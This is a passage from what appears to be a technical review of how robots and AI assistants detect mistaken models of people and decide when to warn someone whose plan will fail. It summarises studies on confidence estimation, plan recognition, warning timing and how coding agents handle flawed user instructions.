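Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). But they saw no clear difference in whether it did the task as they wanted (p = 0.35). This makes sense because a robot whose model leaves out the cup's angle can avoid learning something false when a person twists the cup, but it still can't learn which angle they want.

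### Testing a single hypothesis

The robot's β depends on how well its best hypothesis does. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) instead tests one hypothesis without comparing it to rivals. The hypothesis can be any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action from what has happened so far.

In one example, another agent repeatedly chooses among three actions. A simple score for each step divides the predicted probability of the action the agent took by the predicted probability of the most likely action.

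| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average score is 0.47. An agent that behaved as predicted would average 0.81 over these steps and would score 0.47 or less only about 3 times in 1,000, so the hypothesis already looks doubtful.

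Five steps are few enough to calculate this exactly. For longer interactions and more complicated scores, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy estimate it by sampling:

1. Choose one or more score functions. They used the ratio above and two others. One looks at how far the probability of the chosen action is from that of an action drawn from the hypothesis. The other compares how often each action occurred overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it.
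2. At every step, draw an action at random from the predicted probabilities. This builds up a sampled sequence alongside the real one.
3. Calculate the test statistic T, which is the difference between the scores of the real and sampled sequences, averaged over all the steps so far.
4. Draw more sequences from the hypothesis, typically 50, and calculate T for each of them in place of the real sequence. This gives the range of values to expect if the hypothesis is right.
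5. Fit a skew-normal distribution to these values. This is a bell curve that can lean to one side, as the values often do early in an interaction.
6. Divide the height of the curve at the real T by its height at the peak. If the result is below 0.01, reject the hypothesis.

In symbols, the statistic after t steps is

T = (1/t) Σ_τ Σ_k w_k [z_k(real actions up to τ) − z_k(sampled actions up to τ)]

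where z_k is the kth score function and w_k its weight. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call the result of the last step a p-value, although it is only an approximation to one. An ordinary p-value is the area under the tail of the curve. On a symmetrical bell curve, the height falls to 0.01 of the peak about three standard deviations out, where the ordinary p-value would be roughly 0.002. The test is therefore stricter than the figure of 0.01 suggests.

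The first experiment consisted of 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each. The other agent chose its actions using a new set of random probabilities at every step and ignored what anyone else did. The hypothesis about its behaviour was correct in half the interactions and was a different random behaviour in the other half. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision at close to 100 per cent of steps, whether there were 2, 10 or 20 available actions. The score based on overall frequencies failed when used alone, because in the long run all these random agents take every action about equally often.

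The second set of experiments used agents that respond to the other player. For each of three kinds of agent, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated ten interactions in each of 78 games with two players and two actions per player. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones. Changing the scores made no difference.

The test only uses evidence that happens to arise during the game. Some of the agents were decision trees, in which each branch is a response to the other player's earlier moves. If a player never makes a certain move, it never sees the branch that follows. A hypothesis that is wrong only about that branch will pass the test however long the game goes on.

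With people, the test may also be too strict. No practical model of a person is exactly right, so a test of whether the model is correct will reject any of them given enough data. An assistant needs to know whether its model is close enough to plan with. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which each player checks whether its belief about the others' strategies is within a set distance of the truth, with limits on the chance of a false alarm and of a missed error. Someone still has to choose the distance, and the right one depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

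### Why a wrong model can go unnoticed

A wrong hypothesis can fit by accident, as it did with the people who took the cup around the laptop. This becomes more likely as an agent considers more hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because a large enough set may always contain something that explains the latest action, and the agent will attribute any remaining mismatch to noise. In the extreme case, the set might include Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants nothing and acts mechanically. That hypothesis fits all behaviour, so an agent that took it seriously would never discover that the right one was missing.

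The best remedy is more varied evidence. A wrong hypothesis may fit one movement of a cup by accident, but it is unlikely to fit many movements from different starting points. Repeating the same demonstration helps much less, since the same accident can happen again.

An agent can also wrongly conclude that none of its models is right. Zurek and colleagues note that a very unsteady user heading for a familiar goal can look like someone with a new one.

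Even a justified alarm doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In the cupboard example, a robot that assumes the person knows about the move will infer a low β when the person goes left and ignores the plates. The person may have a false belief, be acting out of habit, or want a tin opener, which the robot never considered. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong rule about how people choose.

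A low β is therefore evidence that the robot has made a modelling error, but not that the person's belief is false. β would also fall if the person were right and the robot wrong, for instance because someone had moved the cups back while the robot was charging. A robot that responded to every drop in β by telling people where the cups are would sometimes misinform them.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, get a more specific diagnosis by giving each feature of a task its own β:

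P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here τ is a demonstration, φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from a laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it while demonstrating. People tend to be consistent about features they attend to, so if the distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, βᵢθᵢ is probably close to zero. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were concentrating on something else. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, because only the product appears in the formula, so it has to ask. The method can find a badly taught feature only if it is already on the robot's list.

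Asking an agent how sure it is would be simpler, but doesn't seem to work well for language models. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examined language-model agents that negotiate with each other. The agents identified their partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Their stated confidence averaged 0.537 when they were right and 0.520 when they were wrong, so it was almost no help in detecting mistakes.

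### Active tests

An agent can get better evidence by choosing actions that reveal more about how the other agent behaves. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy repeated their experiments with a player that moved at random and so saw more of the other agent's responses. The test then rejected wrong hypotheses much more often, especially for agents controlled by decision trees. It remained less accurate for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks can behave almost identically. An assistant in a home would do its job poorly if it acted at random.

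Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, choose actions more deliberately. Someone who is making pancakes and someone who is making muffins both start by mixing batter, so watching them mix it reveals little. The next step is more informative, because one needs a pan and the other a muffin tin. Ghose and colleagues call such a situation a critical decision point, and find it by adding up the disagreements between each pair of goals:

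M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions in situation s if they have goal i, and D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The robot looks several moves ahead and picks actions that lead towards such points without delaying the task too much. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

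However, the robot starts with a fixed list of goals, and the situations that best separate those goals are not the best ones for checking whether the list includes the right one. If one goal predicts that the person will reach for a pan and the other a tin, either choice will seem to confirm one of the goals. To find out whether both are wrong, the robot should look at a situation where they predict the same action. Someone making either dish should reach for the flour, so if they start chopping an onion, that is evidence against both goals. The choice in the worked example with β was so informative for the same reason, since it was the worse option under every hypothesis.

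A household robot could do something similar by asking the person to pass it a cup when it already has a good idea of what they want. If all its hypotheses predict that they will go to the right-hand cupboard and they go to the left-hand one, it should re-examine its assumptions about their beliefs or habits. The request takes only a few seconds, but people may tire of a robot that tests them often.

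### What to do when no model fits

Learning less from a push it could not explain, as the robot arm did, is the mildest response. This is reasonable when the robot can carry on with its task, but it may mean ignoring someone who is trying to prevent an accident. For joint work, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot should stop and ask for clarification.

In Zurek and colleagues' system, a person steers a robot with a keyboard and the robot blends in its own movements. The robot hands back control when the person's route is much worse than the best route to the goal. It estimates β as tk/2 divided by this difference (the excess cost), where t is the number of steps so far and k is the number of directions the person controls. The person's share of control is the smaller of 1 and 1/β. With two directions and ten steps, an excess cost of 2 gives β = 5, so the person keeps 20 per cent of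 the control. An excess cost of 40 gives β = 0.25, so the person has full control.

Eleven people tried this in simulation. When the robot knew their goal, it helped them as much as an older method that ignored confidence. When they wanted to reach a goal it didn't know or pour from a cup, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the older method, which pulled them towards the wrong place. On these tasks they did about as well as with no assistance, as expected when the robot withdraws its help.

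Withdrawing isn't enough if the other party may be dangerous. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, studied a self-driving car with a safety monitor, which takes over when a collision could otherwise become unavoidable. A monitor that allows for anything the other driver could physically do is safe but intervenes constantly. Their monitor uses a model in which drivers either give way or expect others to, and it ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under that model. As β falls, fewer manoeuvres count as unlikely, until the monitor allows for everything the other driver could physically do. The table shows how often each monitor took over in a simulated roundabout.

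| Other driver | Monitor that always assumes the worst | Monitor that uses β |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, ignores the other car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. When the researchers kept the driver model but removed the estimate of β, the car hit the distracted driver in 25 per cent of interactions. They also tested β with a cruder model, in which drivers never react to each other. The car stayed safe, but β was always low in close encounters, and the monitor took over about as often as the one that assumes the worst. Detecting a bad model was therefore enough to prevent collisions, but reducing the number of takeovers also required a better model.

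If there is time, the agent can ask. Merker and colleagues had a robot arm name the feature it was unsure about, for instance by saying it didn't know how to handle the distance to the laptop, and then request more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, this improved the robot's learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned reward got slightly worse when the robot asked without explanation or first showed people what it had learned so far. The gain is small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature.

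Demonstrations take effort, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had the robot show people two possible movements and ask which they preferred. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features and discards its beliefs about badly taught ones, so that its questions focus on the badly taught features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13 per cent after five questions and by up to 30.8 per cent in one case. In a study with 12 people, the new questions helped, as did an explanation of what to look at, and the two together helped more. But if the robot wrongly judges that a feature was badly taught, it discards something it had learned correctly and has to ask about it again.

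An agent can also add to its list of hypotheses. After handing back control, Zurek and colleagues' robot asked for five demonstrations of the new task, learned an objective from them and stored it with the others. People could then pour with less effort than without assistance. For the simpler task of reaching a new goal, the learned objective reduced effort but not error. This solution suits recurring tasks and requires someone willing to teach.

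Other recent systems revise their estimates during an interaction. In Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, a language-model agent plays cooperative cooking games with unfamiliar partners. It estimates which task its partner is doing and calculates how likely the partner's latest actions would be if that estimate were right. If they were very unlikely, and the estimate had been stable and the agent confident in it, the agent drops what it is doing and makes a new plan. It checks this before updating its estimate, because the update would shift the estimate to whichever task best fits the actions, and the contradiction would disappear. Simpler replanning rules could match its score only by replanning more than 100 times a game, roughly a hundred times as often.

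This agent still chooses from a fixed list of tasks. It also can't see how the partner carries out each task, so it assumes the partner works the same way it does. A partner who fetches onions by an unusual route might therefore seem to have changed tasks.

Language models can also write new hypotheses, so an agent doesn't need a fixed list. The program in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) plays rock, paper, scissors and suggests rules that its opponent might be following, such as countering the program's previous move. It accepts a rule once its score passes 0.7, which typically takes three correct predictions in a row. But a rule that guesses at random has a 1 in 27 chance of getting three in a row right, so among 20 such rules guessing independently, there is a 53 per cent chance that at least one does. If no rule passes, the program uses the one it suggested last.

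## When should an assistant warn someone whose plan will fail?

An assistant that has identified someone's false belief still has to decide whether to mention it. Most false beliefs never affect what a person is doing, and people may stop listening to an assistant that corrects all of them. But a warning that comes too late may be useless.

### Which false beliefs matter

A false belief matters only if it changes which plans the person might follow. In the kitchen example, the person doesn't know about the oil in front of the far oven, beyond the one-way door. They may also be wrong about the weather, but no route to an oven depends on it.

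| | Works in the world | Fails in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the person's model | Going to the near oven | Crossing the oil to the far oven |
| Fails in the person's model | A shortcut they wrongly think is blocked | A route they know is blocked |

An assistant needs to warn someone only when their plan is in the top right-hand cell, because they may follow it and it will fail. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut might like a tip, but they will reach the oven anyway. A false belief can also matter at one moment and not at another. For example, the oil is no danger to someone already standing at the near oven.

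### How likely is the plan to fail?

The assistant can see what the person does but not what they plan to do. *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry* (Caglar and Sreedharan, 2024) therefore calculates a probability of failure, P_F, which is the total probability of all the plans that work in the person's model but fail in the assistant's. The method assumes that the assistant knows the person's model and that the assistant's own model is more accurate.

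Listing every possible plan would take far too long, so they build one combined model that follows both versions of events at once:

1. Make two copies of every fact, one for the person's version and one for the assistant's. The person's copies start out as the person believes them to be, and the assistant's as the assistant does.
2. Add one more fact, a marker called "plan_fail", which starts as false.
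3. Let each action change the person's copies exactly as the person expects. The combined model then allows all the plans the person thinks will work, and no others.
4. Whenever an action is performed, check whether its preconditions also hold in the assistant's copies. If they do, update those copies too. If they don't, set the marker to true and leave it there.

The route to the far oven then looks like this:

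| Action | Person's version | Assistant's version | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | At the door | At the door | False |
| Go through it | On the far side | On the far side | False |
| Step onto the oily square | On that square | Step not allowed | True |
| Switch on the far oven | Oven on | No change | True |

If a plan ends with the oven on and the marker true, the person expects it to work, but it will fail. The assistant therefore has to work out which goal the person's actions are leading to, "oven on, marker true" or "oven on, marker false". Planning researchers call this kind of problem goal recognition, and they already have software that estimates the probability of each goal by comparing the costs of the plans that lead to it.

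Suppose the person has set off towards the door. In their model, the whole trip takes 7 steps if they carry on to the far oven and 9 if they turn back to the near one. With one route to each oven and β = 1, noisily rational choice gives

P_F = e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.88

If there were three 7-step routes across the oil, P_F would be 0.96, because the probabilities of all the failing plans add up.

However, the marker becomes true only when the person tries something that can't be done, so it misses plans that fail even though every step can be carried out. Pollack's user, who wanted to keep Tom out of a file, could have set the permissions, and Tom would still have been able to read it. Caglar and Sreedharan state in their proof that every invalid plan sets off the marker, but this one wouldn't. Adding a final step that checks whether the goal holds in the assistant's model would fix this.

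A more serious problem arises if the assistant wrongly assumes that the person knows about the oil, because the combined model then contains no failing plans and P_F is always zero.

### Choosing what to say

If the assistant tells the person everything it knows that they don't, the important fact might get lost. Caglar and Sreedharan look for the smallest correction that leaves no failing plan, which they call minimal intervention information. The correction may add missing facts and remove false beliefs, but each change must bring the person's model closer to the assistant's. A search program tries sets of changes until it finds the smallest set that leaves the combined model with no plan that reaches the goal with the marker true.

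In the kitchen, this set includes every oily square but not the weather, because someone who hears about only one oily square might walk around it onto another. Explanations of an agent's own plan also use a smallest set of facts, but those facts have to justify one plan, while the facts in a warning have to rule out every plan that would fail.

A correction that works at the start of a task will still work later, because the person has fewer failing plans left to choose from. The smallest correction that works therefore never grows as the task goes on. In tests, it shrank in two planning domains and stayed the same in a third. This slightly favors waiting, since a later warning may be shorter.

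But a correction can rule out every failing plan without leaving the person one that works. By this definition, a warning succeeds even if the person is already trapped behind the one-way door, so the assistant also has to consider when to speak.

### Speaking now or waiting

The simplest approach is to warn the person when they are more likely to fail than to succeed. In Caglar and Sreedharan's kitchen, the two ovens are about equally far from the start, so the person's first few steps reveal little about where they are going. The probability of failure is clearly above one half only after they have gone through the door.

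Their second method compares the cost of speaking now with the cost of waiting one more step. The full problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decisions in which the agent can't see part of the situation, here the person's plan. Solving it exactly is usually impractical, so they use an approximation:

cost of waiting = P_F × [q × c_fail + (1 − q) × c_warn]

Here c_fail is the loss from failure and c_warn the loss from giving a warning. Let q be the probability that the person's next step will make the goal unreachable, given that their plan is a failing one. Going through the one-way door counts as such a step, although nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. The formula assumes that if the next step is harmless, the assistant will give its warning right after it. The assistant warns the person now if the loss from waiting would be greater than c_warn.

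Suppose a warning costs 1, failure costs 10, and the person has an even chance of going through the door next. With P_F = 0.88, waiting costs

0.88 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 4.84

so the assistant should speak. The simple threshold would give the same answer here, but the two methods differ if the ovens are equally far away and P_F is 0.5. The threshold method then says nothing, while the cost of waiting is 2.75, so the second method still calls for a warning. If the door is several steps away and q is zero, waiting costs only 0.88 and the assistant can hold off. In the kitchen, the second method warns the person as they reach the door.

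The assistant may also be unsure whether the person has noticed the oil. Suppose it has watched them walk and puts the probability that they haven't at k. Someone who knows about the oil won't choose to cross it, so the probability of failure falls to 0.88k and the expected loss from waiting falls to 4.84k. This is more than the loss of 1 from warning them whenever k is above about 0.21. With these numbers, the assistant should keep quiet only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the person already knows.

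### Tests on simulated people

Caglar and Sreedharan tested both methods on four standard planning domains. In each domain, they made five versions of a person's model by randomly removing five preconditions and delete effects from the correct model, and used each version with five problems. A planning program produced the person's actions. They used two planners to estimate probabilities, and the table shows averages for the slower, more exact one.

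| Domain | Step at which the plan fails | Threshold method warns at step | Threshold method warns too late | Cost-based method warns at step | Computing time in seconds, threshold and cost-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 4.0 | 3.2 | 72% | 0.95 | 3 and 77 |
| Rovers | 7.0 | 6.9 | 96% | 2.9 | 17 and 1,801 |
| Gripper | 3.4 | 3.2 | 96% | 1.2 | 6 and 154 |
| Zenotravel | 4.2 | 3.5 | 84% | 0.5 | 7 and 1,553 |

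The cost-based method never warned too late, even with a faster planner that returns any workable plan. The faster planner cut its computing time to between 73 and 904 seconds, and finding the smallest correction took a further 279 seconds on average. These times are much too long for warning someone who is crossing a kitchen.

The threshold method's figures are odd. In every domain, it warned before the point of failure on average, yet it was too late in most cases. This may be because the two columns count steps from different starting points.

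The tests used simulated people, and the assistant had each one's exact model. The results also don't include how often either method warned someone who didn't need it. That rate matters because an assistant could avoid ever warning too late by listing every known hazard at the start of each task. In Zenotravel, the cost-based method spoke almost that early, after half a step on average.

### A rule that doesn't match its results

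The timing rule as printed can't have produced these early warnings. The theory assumes that failure costs far more than a warning, but in the tests it cost only twice as much. With c_fail = 2 × c_warn, the formula gives a cost of waiting of P_F × (1 + q) × c_warn. Since q can't be more than 1, this exceeds c_warn only if P_F is above one half, and by then the threshold method would already have given a warning. The table shows how high P_F has to be before the printed rule calls for a warning.

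| Probability that the next step is irreversible (q) | Failure costs 10 times a warning | Failure costs twice a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never warns | Never warns |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With the cost ratio used in the tests, the cost-based method should therefore have warned people no earlier than the threshold method. But the paper reports that it warned them two to four steps earlier. Caglar's dissertation repeats the rule, cost ratio and results.

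A missing term may explain this. The formula ignores people whose plans are sound, on the grounds that a sound plan costs nothing. But the assistant doesn't know whose plan is sound, so if it waits one step and then warns, it will also warn some people needlessly. Including those warnings gives

cost of waiting = c_warn + P_F × q × (c_fail − c_warn)

This is greater than c_warn whenever the next step has any chance of being irreversible. An assistant using it would warn very early and never late, as in the reported results. It is only a guess that the tests used something like this version, but the researchers' published code should show whether they did.

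The missing term also undermines a theorem in the paper, which states that the rule never warns later than the best possible policy would. Suppose half of all people have a failing plan. Of these, 5 per cent will take the irreversible step now and the rest will take it one step later. Until then, they behave just like the people with sound plans. If a warning costs 1 and a failure costs 10, the printed formula puts the cost of waiting at 0.5 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.73. This is less than the cost of warning now, so the assistant waits. But 2.5 per cent of all people then fail immediately and the assistant has to warn everyone else, so waiting actually costs 0.025 × 10 + 0.975 × 1 ≈ 1.23. Warning everyone at once would have cost 1.

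Despite these errors, the basic approach of comparing the downsides of speaking with those of waiting is still sensible, and the comparison should clearly include the probability of an irreversible step. But the tests are weak evidence for the paper's particular rule.

### Plans that make no sense

All of this assumes that the person's actions make sense given what the assistant thinks they believe. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) covers what an observer should do when the actions don't make sense. Its method looks for a plan and goal that would explain the actions, and checks whether the plan achieves the goal in the observer's model and in the observer's estimate of the person's model.

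They adapt two of Pollack's terms for the results. In their example, Alice is taking a cake to a party but has the wrong address. Her plan is ill-formed because it works according to her beliefs but not the observer's. As soon as she heads for the wrong address, the observer can tell her the right one. If she instead buys the cake and then throws it away, her plan is incoherent because it wouldn't get a cake to the party according to anyone's beliefs.

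An incoherent plan calls for a different response, since the mistake may be the observer's. Suppose the observer wrongly thinks Alice knows the right address. If she sets off for the wrong one, her plan will make no sense to the observer, even though it follows from what she believes. Shvo and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the observer's estimate of her beliefs is adequate, meaning it agrees with her real beliefs about which goals each plan that fits her actions would achieve. An incoherent plan is therefore a sign that the observer's model is wrong or that she has a goal the observer hasn't considered. Shvo and colleagues recommend that the observer revise its model, for instance by asking her a question, before it tries to help.

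The test doesn't catch every modelling error. If Alice has heard about the change of address and is going to the old one to pick up a friend, the observer may interpret her trip as a coherent mistake and warn her needlessly.

### Telling the person or changing the world

A warning is only one way to rescue a plan. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) gives the example of Bob, a rescue worker who plans to fetch a medical kit from room A. His assistant, also called Alice, knows that the kit is in room B. Alice works backwards through Bob's plan to find what must be true at the start for it to succeed. Bob has to be in the hall and the kit in room A. She and Bob disagree about where the kit is, so she looks for the shortest series of actions that will bring their views of the plan into agreement.

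The assistant can tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A, so they both expect the plan to fail. If the assistant is a robot, it can instead carry the kit to room A, so they both expect the plan to work. Telling him takes one action and moving the kit takes four. In the tests, the planner chose communication in 74 per cent of problems, largely because the researchers had made it take so few actions.

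The method can also handle beliefs about beliefs. If Mary wrongly thinks that Bob knows where the kit is, Alice can correct Mary instead. In the rescue tasks, correcting a simple false belief took about two seconds of computing, but problems with five agents and beliefs nested five deep took 26 minutes.

In an online study, 40 people planned a task after hearing that a supply tent was at the east end of a base, when it was really at the west end. None produced a workable plan at first, but all did after a virtual assistant told them where the tent was. In a second scenario, the share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5 to 95 per cent. The design almost guaranteed these results, because everyone started with a false belief that mattered and then received exactly the fact they needed. The results show that people can use such corrections, but they don't show when an assistant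 should offer them.

The method itself doesn't address timing either. It must be given the person's plan and goal in advance, and it can't weigh the drawbacks of speaking against the chance that the person will notice the problem themselves.

*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, a related project, doesn't require the person's plan to be known (its 2022 technical appendix gives the details). A robot called Pepper sees Alice put a bowl in one cabinet and leave the kitchen. Bob then moves the bowl to another cabinet. When Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup, Pepper infers that she wants to make soup and will look for the bowl where she left it, so it tells her where the bowl is now.

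Pepper considers a set of plans that Alice might follow, and the researchers found that it isn't enough for the two to agree on whether each plan would work. Pepper could tell Alice that the bowl isn't in the first cabinet and then hide it in a third. They would agree that all her plans would fail, and she would still have no bowl. The researchers therefore also required that at least one plan work in both Pepper's model and Pepper's estimate of Alice's. The same requirement would improve Caglar and Sreedharan's definition of a minimal correction, since it would rule out warning the person about the oil after they have gone through the door.

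### Waiting until the person is stuck

Some mistakes do so little harm that an assistant can let people discover them on their own. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which a robot watches simulated people at home and has to stay silent until a false belief or an unstated goal stops someone from making progress. In one scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing while he is busy with other things, then brings him the apple from the refrigerator once he has looked for it and failed to find it.

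Their system, MindClaw, keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks those things are. At each moment, a controller decides whether to update the tables, reason about someone's state of mind, act or do nothing. The researchers compared it with general-purpose models that watched the same scenes and decided directly what to do. All figures are percentages.

| System | Stepped in at the right time when someone needed help | Stayed silent when nobody did | Completed the task |
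|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7 | 99.9 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 99.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 94.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 86.6 | 2.3 |
| OneThinker | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The high scores for silence mean little, because a model can earn one by never acting. OneThinker, a model trained to reason about video, did nothing in every episode, and a smaller Qwen model did nothing in 99 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues average the first two columns, so a robot that never acts scores 50. MindClaw scores 67.8, but it still missed the right moment in almost two out of three cases where someone needed help. The general-purpose models in the comparison are no longer the newest, so current ones might do better.

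Without its separate table of people's beliefs, MindClaw completed no tasks, and its controller failed to call for action in 76 per cent of the cases that required it. Without a set of rules learned from earlier successes and failures, it completed only 3.1 per cent of tasks, and it often hadn't recorded what a person believed, so it had nothing to compare with the facts later.

Waiting until someone is stuck works well when David is looking for an apple, because he loses a few seconds at most and may remember where it is before the robot has to interrupt. The same policy would fail in the kitchen with the one-way door, because by the time the person is stuck, it is too late to help them. An assistant that can only talk has to step in earlier than a robot that can fetch the apple, because the robot can also repair some mistakes after they happen.

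### What a needless warning costs

Caglar and Sreedharan advise against unnecessary warnings because they take up a person's attention and may lead the person to ignore the assistant. The timing rule can't easily account for the second effect because it gives every warning the same penalty and assumes that people always act on warnings. If each false alarm makes the next warning less effective, the penalty for a warning should depend on the assistant's earlier warnings.

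Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested a more immediate drawback, which is that an assistant can't warn someone about one problem while it is still talking about another. In their experiment, 114 people watched a grid of 24 changing numbers from four drones. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four numbers became critical, and people had to click on them. Beforehand, a briefing told them about either most of the coming problems or only a few.

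The conventional assistant in the comparison announced every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other assistant planned its alerts around what the person had learned from the briefing. It said only "battery low" if the person already expected trouble with the third drone's battery, and otherwise named the drone as well. A full alert took 1.5 to 3 times as long to say as a short one, so the planning assistant had time to mention problems that the conventional one never reached.

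People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones and responded to them sooner. Overall, they rated the planning assistant helpful more often and detected more problems when using it, and the researchers found no sign that it was more mentally demanding. The advantage was largest for people who had heard about only a few of the problems, because the assistant used the time it saved to tell them about the others. Simulations had instead predicted that the best-briefed people would benefit most, since they could fill in the most missing details themselves.

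The planning assistant also chose which problems to mention and when, so shorter alerts alone may not explain the improvement. Das and colleagues also controlled what people knew by briefing them, then checked that the briefing had worked. An assistant that wrongly assumed someone expected a battery failure would say "battery low" to a person who might not know which of four drones it meant.

The drone study measures the harm needless words do over a few seconds, but not how many false alarms people will tolerate over months. Caglar plans to ask people whether they prefer help at the beginning of a task or just before a mistake becomes serious. Their answers may well depend on the task. Someone looking for an apple might prefer to be left alone, while someone walking towards an oil spill would probably accept several false alarms for one timely warning.

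## Do language-model agents notice a user's or partner's mistaken belief?

The assistants in the last section either started with a model of the person or built one as a separate step. Many assistants people now use are language models that work as agents, for example by reading and editing a programmer's files and running commands. They usually keep no separate record of what the user believes, so whether they notice a mistaken belief depends on how they interpret the request and the conversation around it.

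### What happens in real coding sessions

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers all chose to install a tool that logs their sessions publicly. Ruan and colleagues used these logs to study how often developers gave flawed instructions and how the agents responded.

They removed sessions that followed a repetitive template and drew 100 at random from the remaining sessions with more than eight turns. Annotators with software experience read each session alongside the project and judged whether the instruction was complete and correct. If it wasn't, they also judged where the flaw came from, whether doing exactly what the user said would have been enough, and how the agent responded.

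| Question | Annotators' answer | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Was the instruction sound? | Complete and correct | 53 |
| | Incomplete | 24 |
| | Incorrect | 14 |
| | Both incomplete and incorrect | 9 |
| Where did the flaw come from? | The user saw only part of the situation | 25 |
| | The user's preferences or past experience | 17 |
| | Something other than the user's state of mind | 5 |
| What did the agent do? | Followed the instruction literally | 22 |
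| | Asked about an ambiguity but accepted the user's framing | 16 |
| | Recognised the problem and adapted | 9 |

Forty-seven per cent of the instructions were flawed, and agents dealt with the flaw in 9 of those 47 sessions (19.1 per cent). Following the instruction literally would not have completed the task in any of the 47.

With so few sessions, the true rate of adapting could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 33 per cent. The sample probably contains more problems than usual, since sessions in which the agent gets everything right the first time tend to be short. The annotators could see how each session turned out, but the agent had to respond without knowing the outcome. An incomplete instruction doesn't necessarily reflect a false belief, because someone may leave out a detail they know. Only 23 of the 100 instructions contained something wrong, and the published counts don't show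 how agents handled those 23.

Users often correct agents themselves. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, the most common agent in the logs, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. Users pushed back after about 46 per cent of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. A language model assigned these labels, and people also push back for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as a bug in the new code. Still, 87.5 per cent of sessions received a success rating of at least 50 out of 100.

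### How often assistants check their understanding

People in conversation normally make sure they understand each other by asking, confirming and correcting, which linguists call grounding. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of conversations between people and language models with a third set in which a person played the assistant. The first two rows of the table give percentages of the user's turns, and the last two give percentages of the assistant's turns.

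| | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18 | 3 |
| User rephrases a request | 5 | 4 |
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2 | 2 |
| Assistant says more than the user asked for | 45 | 5 |

The number of clarifying questions an assistant asks seems a poor measure of how well it understands someone. Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that language models ask for clarification only a third as often as their users do. But the human assistants asked no more often than the models, and users seldom had to correct the human assistants. The tasks in the human conversations were different, which may explain some of this.

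Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one of the datasets, 12 per cent of users' first messages signalled a problem with understanding. When a message signalled such a problem, there was a 30 per cent chance that the next one would too.

The RIFTS test consists of 1,740 opening requests. It uses a model trained to predict, from the opening request alone, whether the user will later have to correct the assistant, clarify something or ask a follow-up question. An assistant passes if it asks the appropriate kind of question when the model predicts that one is needed, and asks nothing otherwise. The seven assistants tested averaged 23 per cent, while choosing at random scored 33 per cent. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent of the time when one was, so they hardly ever asked anything.

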